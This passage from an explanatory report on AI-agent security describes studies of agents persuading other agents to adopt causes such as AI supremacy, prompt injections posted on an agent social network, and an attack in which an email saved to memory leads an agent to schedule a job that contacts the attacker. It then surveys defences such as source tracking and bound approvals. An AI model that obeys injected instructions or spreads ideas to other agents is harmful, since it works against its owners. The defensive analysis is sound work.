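Ideas can also spread by persuasion. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a cause to promote, such as whale welfare or the supremacy of AI, and let it talk to others. They then had agents pass the ideas along chains of up to ten meetings, wiping each agent's conversation after every meeting and keeping only its files. If an infected agent converts a share *p* of the agents it meets, the idea tends to spread when each infected agent meets more than 1/*p* others, which is more than five when *p* is 20%.

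The messages often changed as they spread. One that began as an argument for American dominance ended as a remark about agents' dependence on a type of computer chip and operating system. The altered message kept spreading, so a filter that recognised only the original ideology would have missed later versions. Papadopoulos and colleagues still judge the current risk to be limited, because harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted the AI-supremacy message, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions gave almost complete protection.

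### Agents on public sites

Evidence from public networks shows that agents encounter injections outside laboratories, but not that an infection has spread widely. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had tens of thousands of them at its peak. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 Moltbook posts within 72 hours that contained injections aimed at AI readers. The count measures attempts, and an agent that read such a post may have ignored the injection.

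Agents can also fill sites that were never meant for them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki. People had made only about 20 edits there in the previous decade. A reputation check based on domain age would have rated the wiki highly, although agents had written most of its recent text.

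### Memories that inherit their sources

A system has to carry the original sources with each message to recover the last column of the router table. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, work out how to do this for an agent that runs continuously and keeps long-term memories.

In the main example, an attacker's email recommends a daily health check and includes a web address. The agent saves a summary in its memory. Days later the owner asks it to "set up that daily health-check we got the email about", and it schedules a job that contacts the attacker's address. Because the request comes from the owner, a check on who gave the order would pass. In a small test, a leading model set up the attacker's job in 19 of 20 attempts, even though the summary carried a security warning and was marked as outside content.

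Their remedy gives every stored item a list of sources and applies Denning's rule, so a memory, summary or file inherits every source behind the items that went into it. This includes text the model writes, so rephrasing a stranger's claim doesn't remove the stranger from the list. The rule also covers influence that a reader can't see in the text, as in the number-list experiments. The order for the R300 would list both the customer and the rival's website as sources.

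Before the agent takes an action with lasting or outside effects, such as sending a message or scheduling a job, software outside the model checks the list. It allows the action if the owner trusts every source or has approved that exact action. Maloyan and Namiot prove that no other action can get through if seven assumptions hold. One is that every read and write passes through the tracking software, so the guarantee does not cover a plug-in that bypasses it.

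No deployed system uses the design. The researchers wrote a reference version that passes 42 tests. They also connected five of the ten planned checkpoints for one kind of action, using stand-ins for parts of OpenClaw. They did not measure how many attacks the design blocks or how much useful work it prevents, leaving both for later work.

Simple arithmetic suggests that it could prevent a lot. The risk grows with the length of a history much as it does with the length of an allowlist. If each step independently has, say, a 5% chance of adding untrusted text, the chance that a history of *n* steps contains some is 1 − 0.95^*n*:

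| Steps in the history | Chance that it contains untrusted text |
|---|---|
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

In a 50-step history, about 32 steps on average would come with or after the first untrusted text. Under a strict rule, the owner would have to approve every action with outside effects during those steps. An agent that did all its browsing in a few separate sessions would need fewer approvals, because its other sessions would contain no untrusted text.

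Long-term memory makes the problem worse. A task that retrieves an old note inherits the note's sources, and a summary of old notes inherits all of theirs. After a year, one summary might accurately list 300 websites as sources without showing the purchasing agent which one made the claim about the R200. Recording sources for each sentence would be more useful, though a model that has read ten pages can't always identify which of them shaped a sentence.

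Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI*, propose a shared ledger that records the source and trust level of text as it moves between agents. A separate agent checks each output against the ledger before passing it on. The trust scores for text come from a classifier that looks for injections, so the ledger mainly passes along the results of content inspection. The classifier would probably give the rival's claim a good score. The system detected 94% of injections, compared with 52% for keyword filtering, but these figures come from a prototype built around older models.

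### Ways to restore trust

A person can approve an action that the rules would otherwise block. Maloyan and Namiot tie each approval to a hash of the exact action, including its inputs and destination. The approval expires, works only once and arrives through a separate device the model can't control, so an attacker can't reuse it for a second payment or a different address.

The person can still misread a long request or, like Maya with the plumber's account number, lack the information to judge it. A request to approve one R300 for £90 leaves out the false claim behind the router customer's order. Showing her the claim and its source would help more, for example that only the R300's maker reports an end to updates for the R200. Even then, her approval of the purchase wouldn't show that the claim is true.

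Independent rechecking tests the claim directly. The purchasing agent could look up the R200 on its manufacturer's support page, where it would find that updates continue. This works well when an authoritative source exists and the agent can reach it. It fails if the checker reads the same rival page, or another agent's summary of it, and treats that as independent confirmation.

For code, Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. Hidden tests would catch code that merely returns the answer a faulty visible test expects. But they check only the cases their designers thought of, and an error shared by the visible and hidden tests would still go undetected.

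Restricted output formats, like the yes-or-no answers in FIDES, can also stop an injection from copying itself between agents. If the research agent must choose one of eight router models, its answer carries at most three bits of information. Such formats are impractical when the work is free text or code, as with the shared files and programs in these experiments. Adding even one open-ended field, such as a box for the agent's reasons, brings back most of the risk.

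Restricting the format of an agent's replies doesn't prevent false replies that fit the format. If the purchasing agent asks only whether the R200 still gets security updates, the research agent can falsely answer "no", and the customer will get a router she doesn't need.
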